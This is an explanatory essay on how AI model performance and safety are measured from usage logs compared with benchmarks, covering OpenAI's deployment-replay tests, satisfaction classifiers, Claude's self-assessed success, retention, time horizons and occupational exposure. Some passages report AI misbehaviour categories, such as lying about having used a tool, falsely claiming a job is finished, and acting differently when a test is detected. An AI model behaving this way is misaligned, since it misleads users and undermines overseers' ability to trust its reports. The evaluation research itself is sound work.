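AI companies can go further than outsiders because they have the conversations themselves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on old ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent use, keeps each conversation up to and including that message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about having used a tool. After the release, OpenAI runs the same check on real conversations with the new model and compares the results.

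This test weights topics by how often users raise them. If 1% of users' messages are about medicines, about 1% of the test will be too. The tested model is also less likely to detect that it is being tested, which matters because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

Williams and colleagues compared replayed conversations with OpenAI's usual "challenging prompts", which come from conversations that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 92% of cases. The challenging prompts did so in 54%, little better than chance. Both sets of prompts came from real users, so the difference comes largely from how OpenAI selected them.

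The method did less well against the much simpler prediction that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, its estimate was more accurate than the previous model's rate in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better overall. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate had changed less. Replaying conversations was therefore more useful when behaviour changed, which is also when a company most needs a warning.

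The replay's worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model pointlessly uses its search tool as a calculator. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. Changes in what users asked between one model and the next mattered much less. With perfectly simulated tools, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

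OpenAI's test also leaves out a lot of use, including business accounts, API and Codex traffic, and conversations with attached files. It generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would react to the new model. It measures misbehaviour but doesn't measure whether the reply helped. OpenAI says the technique could apply to any property of a deployed model. In principle, a company could use it to score answers to users' recent questions, but it would first need a reliable way to judge their quality.

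Outsiders can try a rougher version of this with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations on five OpenAI models and compared the results with OpenAI's private figures. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about three on average, even though the conversations were two to three years old and came from an unusual group of users. But for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a job, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. The WildChat conversations took place before people were using agents, so they contain few opportunities for these kinds of misbehaviour.

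### Why some tests shouldn't match use

A benchmark that copied everyday use exactly would be a bad test for rare events. A random sample of n conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one case of an event only if the event's rate is about 3 ÷ n or higher, which is three in 100,000 for a sample of 100,000. If a model gave someone seriously dangerous instructions once in every ten million messages, a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain no cases 99% of the time. But ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so at that rate there would be about 1,800 cases a week.

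Testers can find such failures only by looking for them with prompts far more dangerous than average. Williams and colleagues accept this and describe traditional evaluations as crucial for stress tests and rare risks. They propose replaying conversations to estimate how often known problems occur, which testers can't learn from deliberately difficult prompts.

Even a buyer who cares only about everyday use may want to give some rare tasks extra weight. One way is to multiply each task's frequency by the harm a mistake would do. If one request in 10,000 concerns the dose of a medicine, and a mistake on it does 5,000 times as much harm as a typical mistake elsewhere, such as a clumsy email, dosage questions should make up about a third of the total weight. Usage logs can supply the frequency, but somebody has to estimate the harm.

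Usage logs are also a poor basis for weighting tasks that models can't do yet. People stop asking for things that don't work, so a test based on last year's use would mostly check whether a new model can do what old ones already did. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses could use test results on such tasks to decide whether to try AI on a new task. Their estimates of the time models could save on such tasks are based on the same kind of invented work.

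Tests that don't resemble ordinary use can still rank models in much the same order as tests that do. Sheahan and Carroll had a model judge replies from 15 models to ordinary WildChat prompts, then compared the results with those from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long, high-stakes scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. Among the 11 models that appeared in both, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and serious failures, and testers would need to report those separately.

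Another advantage of fixed tests is that their weights stay the same. Technical help fell from 13.5% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 4.6% in September 2026. If OpenAI had weighted its scores by use and treated all technical help as coding, model A's average would have dropped from 72.7 to 70.9 and B's would have risen from 78.7 to 79.5, though neither model had changed. Publishing a separate score for each kind of task avoids this problem and lets the shop owner and the software company apply their own weights.

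## How success in logs compares with benchmark scores

A buyer who weights tasks by their own use still needs a score for each kind of task. Benchmark designers get scores from an answer key or a program that checks the result. Usage logs have no answer key, so researchers estimate success from what the user wrote next, a language model's assessment of the exchange, or whether customers came back and kept paying.

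### The user's next message

A user's next message can suggest whether the model's answer was good. After asking for a refund policy, a shop owner who replies "perfect, thanks" probably got a good answer, and one who replies "no, shorter, and drop the legal stuff" probably didn't. Chatterji and colleagues used this idea in their 2025 ChatGPT study. According to *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?*, a summary of the paper by the company Solveo, a classifier labelled each exchange good, bad or unknown based on the user's next message.

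Good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. Leaving out the unknown ones, that is a rise from 75% to just over 80%. The ratio varied a lot by topic:

| Topic | Good exchanges for each bad one | Good as a share of good and bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-expression | Over 7 | Over 87% |
| Technical help | 2.7 | 73% |
| Multimedia | 1.7 | 63% |

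A change in topics explains little of the overall rise in good exchanges. David Deming reports in forklightning that technical help fell from nearly 12% of messages to 5% in a year. Moving 7% of messages from a topic with 73% good exchanges to one with 80% would raise the overall share by half a percentage point, and the growth of multimedia tended to lower it. The model may have improved, users may have learned what to ask, or dissatisfied users may have left.

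The unknown exchanges are a bigger problem. People often close the window once they have what they want, but also when they give up. Suppose that out of 100 exchanges, 32 are good, 8 are bad and 60 are unknown. The ratio of good to bad is four to one, but the true success rate could be from 32% to 92%.

*When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) tested how much a user's next message helps a classifier tell whether the user was satisfied. In one collection of chats, the next message raised the classifier's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on satisfied and dissatisfied users) from about 75% to about 95%. In chats from a public chatbot, whose users didn't always have to explain what was wrong with a bad reply, it raised a related score only from 65 to 71 out of 100. Some of the difference is because the classifier hadn't trained on the public chatbot's chats. ChatGPT's users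 are more like the public chatbot's users, since they don't have to explain what was wrong.

*WildFeedback* (2024) used GPT-4 to detect signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, jokes and following the model's advice. GPT-4 was right in 91.7% of cases, but a program that never found any satisfaction would have been right in about 85%. This baseline can be estimated from GPT-4's precision and recall, which were both about 73%. It missed 27% of the satisfied cases and wrongly flagged about as many others. Together these errors made up 8.3% of all cases, so only about 15% of cases were satisfied. Some of the signs are also ambiguous. One is sharing more personal details, which people also do when the first answer did not address their question.

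Human readers struggle with this task too. Thoughtful Technologist reports that annotators for the ChatGPT study agreed on the quality of exchanges with a kappa of only 0.13, compared with 0.46 for topics. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.13 means they agreed about 57% of the time, so the label on any single exchange is nearly useless. Averages over many exchanges can still be useful, because random mistakes mostly shrink the gaps between topics. However, systematic mistakes can create gaps. People discussing their feelings probably say thank you more often than people fixing a spreadsheet, and this alone would raise the ratio for self-expression.

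Chatterji and colleagues also compared the classifier with users' own ratings. National Review quotes their finding that both the classifier and users gave better ratings to "asking" messages, in which people want information or advice. This agreement is some evidence that the classifier detects how users feel, but not that the answers were correct, because both measures depend on the user's opinion.

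Users can be happy with a wrong answer. Suppose the shop owner asks whether the law lets them refuse refunds on sale items, gets a confident but false reply, and thanks the model. The exchange counts as good. If the model had written a spreadsheet formula that didn't work, the owner would have complained within a minute. The ratios therefore partly measure how easily people notice mistakes. United Nations University treats the low satisfaction with images and technical help as a clue to when users should double-check. Checking may matter more in topics where people seem satisfied, since errors there can go unnoticed.

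Code can also contain errors that users don't notice. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research in which systems that scored well on coding benchmarks still introduced security vulnerabilities in nearly 40% of their solutions. A user whose web page loads properly would have no reason to complain.

### Claude's judgement of Claude's work

For its January 2026 report, Anthropic had Claude judge whether Claude had completed each task. Claude rated 67% of chat conversations and 49% of API records as successful. In chat, it rated 78% of requests for help with personal life and everyday tasks as successful, but only 61% of requests for software development.

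Anthropic suggests that chat does better because users can clarify and correct. But an API record may cover only one step of a longer job. If a coding agent opens the right file and stops, that may be a useful step, but a judge who sees only that reply could easily mark it as a failure. The two rates therefore don't measure how often API customers ultimately got what they needed.

Claude also estimated how long each task would take a person alone and how long it took the person with Claude. Anthropic divides the first time by the second to get a *speed-up*:

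S = time alone ÷ time with Claude.

On average, Claude cut the estimated time to complete a task from 3.1 hours to 15 minutes in chat and from 1.7 hours to five minutes through the API.

Anthropic measured difficulty by the years of schooling a person would need to understand the prompt. In chat, the speed-up was about 9 times for prompts at high school level (12 years) and about 12 times for those at college level (16 years). The success rate fell from 70% for tasks below high school level to 66% for college-level ones. Anthropic concludes that harder tasks still gain more after allowing for failures. Multiplying each speed-up by its success rate supports this, giving about 6.3 for the easier tasks and 7.9 for the harder ones.

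The result changes if people have to do failed tasks again themselves. With a success rate of p, the average time, as a fraction of the time alone, is 1/S for the attempt plus 1 − p for the repeats. The net speed-up is then

1 ÷ (1/S + 1 − p).

This is about 2.4 for both the easier and the harder tasks, so the advantage of harder tasks disappears. The calculation is pessimistic because a failed draft often contains something useful, but it leaves out the time people spend discovering that an attempt has failed, which is probably longer for harder tasks.

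Anthropic had estimated that Claude's speed-ups could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over a decade. Adjusting for success rates lowered the estimate to 1.2 points using chat data and 1.0 using API data.

Anthropic checked the success classifier against a human researcher's ratings of a small set of chats, which staff could read because users had given feedback on them. For the API, it used internal and invented examples. Anthropic acknowledges that neither set is typical of real use. People who leave feedback may have had unusually good or bad experiences. The classifier's answers to a simple question about success matched the human ratings better than its answers to a more detailed one. Anthropic describes its measures as "directionally accurate", so they are better for comparing kinds of task than for establishing that exactly 67% of chats succeeded.

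A human reader and Claude can also make the same mistake. If Claude wrongly believes that a shop can refuse refunds on sale items, it may give that answer and then judge it a success, and a researcher without legal training might agree.

In earlier work, Anthropic found that Claude's time estimates correlated with the actual time people spent on software tasks. But a correlation doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. If Claude doubled every estimate of how long a person needs alone, the correlation would stay the same and every speed-up would be twice as large.

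Even an accurate speed-up describes only what happens while a person is using the model. Mondal and Bhardwaj distinguish between two comparisons. The first compares what people can do with help to what they could do without it at the same moment. The second compares their abilities before and after using the system. Anthropic's speed-up is the first kind. For coursework, the second is usually more important, and it would require testing students without Claude.

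### Customers who return and pay

OpenRouter's customers can change models by editing a name in their code, so continued use of a model could be a sign of its quality. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped each model's users into *cohorts* by the month they started and counted how many used the model again in later months. About 40% of the people who started using Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in month five. Retention was poor in every cohort for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick.

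Aubakirova and colleagues explain the successful cohorts with what they call the "glass slipper" effect. Some developers have a job that no model can do yet, so they try each new one. When a model finally works, they build their software around it and have little reason to switch. The researchers suggest that such cohorts may be the best predictor of a model's lasting advantage.

The explanation is plausible, but if it is right, retention is a poor measure of a model's current quality. A developer may know that a better model exists and stay because rebuilding the software would be expensive. Early users may also be unusually committed, whichever model they choose. The comparison with later cohorts is limited too, because the data ends in November 2025 and people who started using Gemini 2.5 Pro after June had less time to leave.

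Some customers also leave for reasons other than failure. If a company tests a model on OpenRouter, likes it and starts buying it directly from Google, the company looks like a lost user. So does a developer who moves to a newer version of the same model. DeepSeek's models were the most heavily used open-weight family on the platform, yet Aubakirova and colleagues found no stable early cohort for them. Some DeepSeek users left and came back two or three months later. The researchers think these people tried the alternatives and found DeepSeek better, but a new project or a change in price could also explain their return.

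Retention also takes months to measure. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of feedback in developers' prompts, points out that retention shows that users were dissatisfied but not why. A quicker measure for code completion tools is the share of suggestions that programmers accept. This works less well for chat, where users often have no suggestion to accept.

Willingness to pay might be a better signal, since customers can usually find a cheaper model. Aubakirova and colleagues compared models' prices with their use and found that, on average, a model that cost 10% less had only about 0.5–0.7% more use. They conclude that demand is "relatively price-inelastic", meaning that customers respond little to price.

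That conclusion doesn't follow from the chart. The *price elasticity of demand* is

E = percentage change in use ÷ percentage change in price,

when one model's price changes and everything else stays the same. The chart compares different models, and the expensive ones are often better. Suppose that halving any model's price would double its use, which is an elasticity of about −1. Suppose also that models costing 10% more are good enough to attract about 10% more use at any given price. The two effects would cancel out and the line would be flat, even though customers cared a great deal about price.

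In the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about $1.96 per million tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash about $0.15, yet Claude had roughly one and a half times as much use. This doesn't mean that Google could increase Gemini's use by raising its price to match Claude's.

Use can also affect price. The study measures what customers paid, and frequent users pay less per token because the provider can store and reuse parts of their prompts. Aubakirova and colleagues write that total use "soared" when some efficient models became cheaper. If the flat line measured how customers respond to price, halving a price would raise use by only about 4%. Estimating the elasticity would require data from before and after a price change, preferably when no rival released a new model.

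The prices do show that some customers consider the expensive models worth the money. If each attempt costs c, a person spends h checking it, and the model succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

(c + h) ÷ p.

Suppose checking each attempt costs $5. A model that costs $0.20 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time then costs about $5.80 per success, while one that costs $0.02 and succeeds 30% of the time costs about $16.70. A customer could sensibly pay ten times as much per attempt for the better model. But if nobody checks the software's output, or if both models do the task well, the cheaper model would be the better choice. The price customers pay therefore reflects their task and the cost of checking as well as the model's quality.

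### Task length in Claude's logs and METR's tests

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. Anthropic looked for a similar point in its logs by plotting each O*NET task's success rate against Claude's estimate of the time a person would need. In the API data, success fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more.

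Anthropic then estimated where success would fall to 50%, and compared the results with METR's figures for software tasks:

| Source | Task length at 50% success |
| --- | --- |
| Claude API log, November 2025 | 3.5 hours |
| Claude chat log, November 2025 | About 19 hours |
| METR's test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 hours |
| METR's test of Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |

The logs predate Opus 4.5, so Sonnet 4.5 is the closer comparison. Its benchmark figure of two hours is encouragingly similar to the 3.5 hours from the API logs, but this may be partly luck. API success falls by roughly three percentage points for each extra hour of task length, so if Claude overestimated success by five points, the length at which half of tasks succeed would drop from 3.5 hours to about two.

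The 19-hour figure is much less certain. Anthropic got it by extending a straight line well beyond the average task. If the line passes near the average chat, with 67% success at 3.1 hours, success falls by about one percentage point per extra hour. A fall of 1.5 points per hour would put the 50% mark at 14 hours, and a fall of 0.7 would put it at 27. Each dot on the chart is also an average for a type of task. A type that averages four hours may consist mostly of one-hour jobs and a few very long ones, so the line doesn't show how often Claude succeeds at an individual four-hour job.

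In chat, the user can also divide the work into steps and correct mistakes along the way. Suppose a job has ten steps and the model gets each one right 93.3% of the time. Without corrections, it completes the job 50% of the time. If the user notices every mistake and the model gets one more try at each failed step, the success rate rises to about 96%. The model is just as likely to make a mistake on each try, so the gain comes from the user's checking. METR tests how well models work alone, whereas the chat log measures what people and Claude achieve together.

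A benchmark has a scoring rule, so a program that looks convincing can still fail. In the log, Claude judges success only from the text of the conversation, so it can't tell whether a shop's new ordering system later crashed. But the log also includes business plans and difficult emails, which are hard to write a scoring rule for.

### When users choose the tasks

METR gives every model a fixed set of tasks, while Claude's users choose what to ask. Suppose a model would succeed on 40 of a company's 100 tasks. Staff send it only the 50 they expect it to complete, and it succeeds on 35. The log shows a success rate of 70%, but a test of all 100 would show 40%.

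The model would have succeeded on only five of the 50 tasks that staff kept back, or 10%. The full rate is the average of the two groups:

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

The log contains only the 70% success rate on tasks that staff handed over. Unless someone tests the tasks they kept back, the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. A manager who plans to hand over every task needs the 40% figure, while one whose staff will go on choosing carefully needs something closer to 70%.

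This kind of selection can also hide progress. Suppose a better model would succeed on 60 of the 100 tasks. Staff notice the improvement and send it 80 tasks, of which 56 succeed. The success rate in the log is still 70%, even though the company now gets 56 completed tasks instead of 35. Anthropic warns that stronger models may not improve its chart, because users may bring them harder versions of similar tasks. METR's time horizons could therefore increase severalfold while success rates in the logs barely change.

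Selection can also make a model look worse in the log than it would in a full test, if people do the easy tasks themselves and ask for help only when they are stuck. Claude estimated that users could have done 82% of software development requests and 96% of requests about everyday life without help, so most people weren't asking for help only with tasks they couldn't do, though they may still have found those tasks hard.

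Differences between countries suggest that the choice of tasks affects success rates. Countries whose users write prompts that take more education to understand have lower success rates on average. Anthropic suggests this may be because more educated users attempt harder tasks. Among US states, such prompts are instead associated with higher success rates, but the relationship is no longer statistically significant once Anthropic controls for income and other features of use. A country's success rate is therefore a poor measure of how well its users use Claude.

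### Why longer-standing users succeed more often

In its March 2026 report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with other users. Claude rated the earlier group's conversations as successful about five percentage points more often.

Long-standing and newer users may differ in success partly because they bring different tasks. To test this, Anthropic used a regression with *fixed effects*, which compared the two groups only within the same O*NET task and the same narrow group of requests, such as valuing specific companies. The gap shrank to about three points. It was about four points when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work.

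Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice. Long-standing users refine work with Claude over several exchanges more often than newer users do, and less often hand over a task with little further input. This gives them more chances to correct mistakes, and they may also have learned to write clearer requests.

But the gap could appear without anyone learning, if less successful users are more likely to leave. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 55%, for an average of 67.5%. After six months, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second still use Claude. If their success rates don't change, the remaining users average 71.7%, about four points more than new users.

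Anthropic's controls can't rule this out, because the two groups could be doing the same tasks with the same model in the same country. Anthropic acknowledges that the controls also can't show whether early users were more skilled from the start. It expects that, over time, it will be better able to separate these explanations from learning.

The four-point gap is therefore good evidence that long-standing users differ from newer ones, but weak evidence that practice made them better. To measure learning, Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time, including those who later left, and account for improvements in Claude. Someone who did better in February than in the previous August may have been using a better model.

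## Tasks models can do but people seldom give them

Usage logs leave out tasks that people never give a model. Researchers look for these tasks by comparing measures of *exposure*, or how much of an occupation's work AI affects or could affect. *Theoretical exposure* is the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could in principle do or speed up. *Observed exposure* is the share that people already do with a model, according to usage logs. *Self-reported exposure* is the share that workers think AI could do.

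### How researchers calculate exposure

The most widely used theoretical measure is β, from the 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs* by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 score each O*NET task. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise.

At Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), in *Labor market impacts of AI*, combined these scores with Claude traffic from August and November 2025. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, write out the resulting score for a task as

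r = 1[n ≥ 100] × 1[β ≥ 0.5] × α.

Here n is the number of work-related records of the task, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The last term, α, is 0.5 if people only use Claude to help with the task and 1 if they fully automate it. An occupation's observed exposure is the average of r over its tasks, weighted by the share of working time each task takes.

Suppose a computer programmer has only four tasks. The figures below are invented, and α rises in proportion to the automated share:

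| Task | Share of time | β | Claude records | Share automated | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write and revise programs | 50% | 1 | 20,000 | 80% | 0.9 |
| Find and fix errors | 30% | 1 | 15,000 | 80% | 0.9 |
| Agree with colleagues what a program should do | 10% | 0.5 | 60 | 50% | 0 |
| Train new programmers | 10% | 0 | 150 | 20% | 0 |

Theoretical exposure, the time-weighted average of β, is 85%. Observed exposure is 72%, close to the 75% that Massenkoff and McCrory report for real programmers. Discussions with colleagues score zero because they have fewer than 100 records. Training scores zero because GPT-4's 2023 rating was that a model couldn't halve the time it takes, even though people use Claude for it.

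A researcher measures self-reported exposure by asking programmers to choose a percentage range. If 40% choose a range with a midpoint of 50% and the rest choose one with a midpoint of 70%, the average is 62%.

The time shares are estimates, and using them can change exposure figures a lot. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) puts the theoretical exposure of data entry keyers at 0.77 when weighting tasks by their O*NET classification as core or supplemental, and at 0.94 when weighting them by estimated time.

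### The gap in Anthropic's figures

Massenkoff and McCrory report that language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but actual use of Claude covered only 33%. About 30% of US workers were in occupations with no observed exposure, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders.

Since α can be as low as 0.5, the 33% figure means that tasks that pass the threshold could make up 33% to 66% of working time. Even if people used Claude for every feasible task, observed exposure would stay well below theoretical exposure as long as they mostly worked alongside it. Yu (2026) also warns in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* that the measure "is not simply observed adoption", because it includes the theoretical scores.

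The figure also doesn't measure the share of work that people do with AI. The threshold is 100 records, or about 0.0025% of a sample of roughly four million, so a task can pass it even if only a tiny fraction of the people who do that task for a living have ever used Claude.

Tasks that Claude should in theory help with, those with a β of 0.5 or 1, account for 97% of its use. But most feasible tasks don't reach the threshold. Mouchel and colleagues found that only 7.6% of the tasks they could match had a score above zero.

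### Simulated workers in EconEvals

Wan and colleagues, whose benchmarks sort questions by occupation, also estimated how much time a chatbot could save on nearly every O*NET task. They had a language model play a worker in an interview with a labour economist. The simulated worker:

1. describes their job, employer and experience, and then the task;
2. breaks the task into steps and says how many minutes each takes;
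3. looks at a sample prompt for the task and a model's reply to it;
4. estimates how many minutes a chatbot with that ability would save on each step.

The researchers ran this three times per task and took the median saving. In one example, a programmer designs and plans software in eight steps. The chatbot saves 10 of the 45 minutes spent reading the existing code and 25 of the 45 minutes spent outlining the core algorithm. Across all eight steps, it saves 115 of 290 minutes, or 40%, before the researchers remove steps that don't belong to the task.

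A task counts as exposed if using a model would save at least 25% of the time it takes. By that standard, at least half of the tasks are exposed in 46.6% of US occupations. If an occupation's tasks all took equally long, it could qualify by saving 25% of the time on half of them, which is only 12.5% of total working time.

A more common method has a model rate each task against a list of AI abilities, without breaking it into steps. Wan and colleagues also tried this and got 68.7% of occupations. For taking restaurant reservations, the list-based method gave a saving of 80–100% and the simulation gave 0–25%, partly because a chatbot can't update the waiting list or call customers unless someone connects it to the restaurant's systems. The simulation's estimate is more believable here, but no real host checked or timed the steps.

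Of the 7,159 tasks that Wan and colleagues count as exposed, 5,681 (79.4%) had little or no Claude use. Much of this is due to the threshold for counting a task as used. Only 2,017 tasks passed it, so even if all of them were exposed, about 72% of exposed tasks would still have counted as unused. Claude use follows the exposure estimates to some extent, since 73% of the tasks that passed are exposed, compared with around 40% of all O*NET tasks.

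The simulated workers most often named physical work as the reason a chatbot wouldn't save much time. The main obstacles that an employer could remove were privacy and proprietary systems, such as a company database that the chatbot can't reach. The researchers count some tasks as not exposed because of these obstacles. The same obstacles may also contribute to people's neglect of the 5,681 exposed tasks, though they don't directly explain it. One of those tasks is keeping an online merchant's accounts, where the predicted saving includes time spent comparing bank statements with payment records, and many merchants might hesitate to upload either.

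### What Claude users say about their jobs

In its 2026 survey linked to usage logs, Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Users chose from five ranges, from "almost none" to "nearly all", and Anthropic treated each answer as the midpoint of its range.

Self-reported exposure was generally higher than observed exposure, even though respondents applied a strict test of ability. It was lower than theoretical exposure, as expected from the definitions, because a model can halve the time a task takes without being able to do it alone.

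Almost six in ten respondents chose a higher range for the following year than for the present, and over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

The sample is very selective. Anthropic contacted Claude users at random, but users chose whether to answer, and Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June. Only 12% of the linked respondents were women. About 30% worked in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers.

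Anthropic compared the measures within occupations, so the large number of programmers can't by itself explain the gap. But accountants who use Claude every week may think more highly of it than other accountants do. The sample also had too few women, who handed over whole tasks less often than men in similar occupations. People who handed over fewer tasks reported lower exposure, so a balanced sample would probably have given somewhat lower figures. People with at least 15 years' experience put AI's share of their tasks about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did, most often because they thought AI lacked judgment and knowledge of the context.

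### Why use is low

Some estimates of what models can do are too high. Replacing a list of abilities with a step-by-step account removed about a third of the occupations from Wan and colleagues' total. Theoretical exposure also depends on how much credit a task gets when the software it needs doesn't exist yet, and the right amount can't be determined from usage logs. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated Eloundou and colleagues' scores with different credits for such tasks. The number of US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 was 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit, and 74.1 million with full credit.

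Better estimates of ability also predict use better. Among tasks that Eloundou and colleagues considered feasible, their β scores a task with Claude use above one without it 54% of the time (counting ties as half), only slightly more often than chance. Mouchel and colleagues averaged new ratings by seven open-weight models, without using any Claude data, and these averages score the used task higher about 65% of the time. Even so, they leave most of the pattern of use unexplained.

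Estimates of models' abilities can also be too low. Eloundou and colleagues assumed a model that could read at most 2,000 words and knew no recent facts, and Wan and colleagues simulated a chatbot without access to an employer's systems. Agents that can open files and use software can save time on tasks where neither method would predict a saving.

Slow adoption probably explains a good deal of the rest. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, finds that adoption varies widely even among occupations with similar exposure. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), which examines companies' use of ChatGPT, concludes that after firms buy access, they still have to find valuable uses and fit them into existing work. This takes time and may not be worthwhile for small tasks. If a chatbot saves three minutes on a weekly task and a worker needs an hour to learn to use it well,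 the worker breaks even after 20 weeks.

Even with more time and training, people may never use language models for every task the models can do. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) presents an economic model in which supervising AI takes time from a worker's other tasks, so using it for part of the work can be better than using it for all of it.

Rules or a lack of access to data can stop people from using a model for a task at all. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills and sending prescription details to pharmacies. Eloundou and colleagues gave this task a β of 1, which seems right for the writing involved, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. A clinic might forbid staff to put patients' details into a chatbot, or its prescription software might not connect to one.

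People may also be doing the work with a product that Anthropic can't see, such as a legal research service built on a rival's model. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) shows how much the mix of customers affects exposure measures. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of US jobs, but their tasks account for only 0.7% of Claude conversations. Massenkoff and McCrory had found that occupations with higher observed exposure have slightly weaker official forecasts of job growth. When Yin and Ogut reweighted the measure to match the US workforce, that relationship shrank by 45%. This is good evidence that Claude's mix of customers affects the results, but it doesn't show that people are doing the missing tasks with other products.

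Finally, the threshold can give rare tasks a score of 0. If Claude use were spread evenly over O*NET's 18,796 tasks, each would get about 0.005% of the traffic, only twice the minimum. In the programmer example, 40 more records of discussions with colleagues would raise that task's score from 0 to 0.75 and the occupation's observed exposure from 72% to 79.5%. Anthropic found that occupations stay in much the same order under many choices of method. This supports the ranking, but every occupation's exposure could rise substantially without changing it.

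### Telling the explanations apart

Anthropic could test the last explanation by publishing how many tasks fall just below the threshold, or by taking a larger sample and counting how many more tasks reach it. Testing the other explanations requires evidence from outside its logs.

Researchers could draw 200 tasks at random from the 5,681 and have people in those occupations do each one with and without a model, while someone times them and checks the results. If the model saves no time on a task, the estimate of its ability was too high. For the remaining tasks, researchers could ask a representative group of workers whether they already use another product, whether their employer forbids using a model, and whether the model can access the necessary files. With 200 tasks, they could estimate how often each explanation applies, to within about seven percentage points.

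To find out why adoption is slow, an employer could give randomly chosen staff access to a model and training in it, then track everyone's use for a year. If use rises among the trained staff and stays high, lack of practice was part of the problem. If it rises and then falls back, the time saved was probably not worth the effort of supervising the model.

### When heavy use hides poor results

Heavy use also doesn't prove that a model does a task well. Wan and colleagues predict savings of less than 25% for 539 (27%) of the 2,017 tasks that passed the threshold for Claude use. Some of these predictions may be wrong, but people may also be trying Claude on tasks where it helps very little. Lee and colleagues point out that the same log entry could come from someone experimenting or from someone who relies on the model.

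People may also use a model for only a small part of a task. A mechanic, for example, might have Claude write up an engine inspection but still has to inspect the engine. Mouchel and colleagues rated between 12% and 24% of the tasks with observed use as having no exposure, depending on the version of their index. Most of these tasks included some drafting or paperwork, but the slow part was other work.

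Failure can even increase recorded use. If people repeat a request until it works, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, they need 1/p attempts on average. That is about 1.1 requests per finished job at a 90% success rate, and four at 25%. If people finished the same number of jobs of each kind, a log of requests would contain more than three times as many for the task the model does badly.

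Early figures from the Economic Index are easy to misread in this way. Anthropic reported that about 36% of jobs had some use of AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. "Some use" could mean a few conversations, perhaps with people outside the occupation, and the figure doesn't account for the quality of Claude's answers. In the January 2026 report, Appel and colleagues weighted each task by its importance in the job and by Claude's success rate, which was based on Claude's own judgements of its work. This changed which jobs looked most exposed, although data entry keyers and database architects still scored highly.
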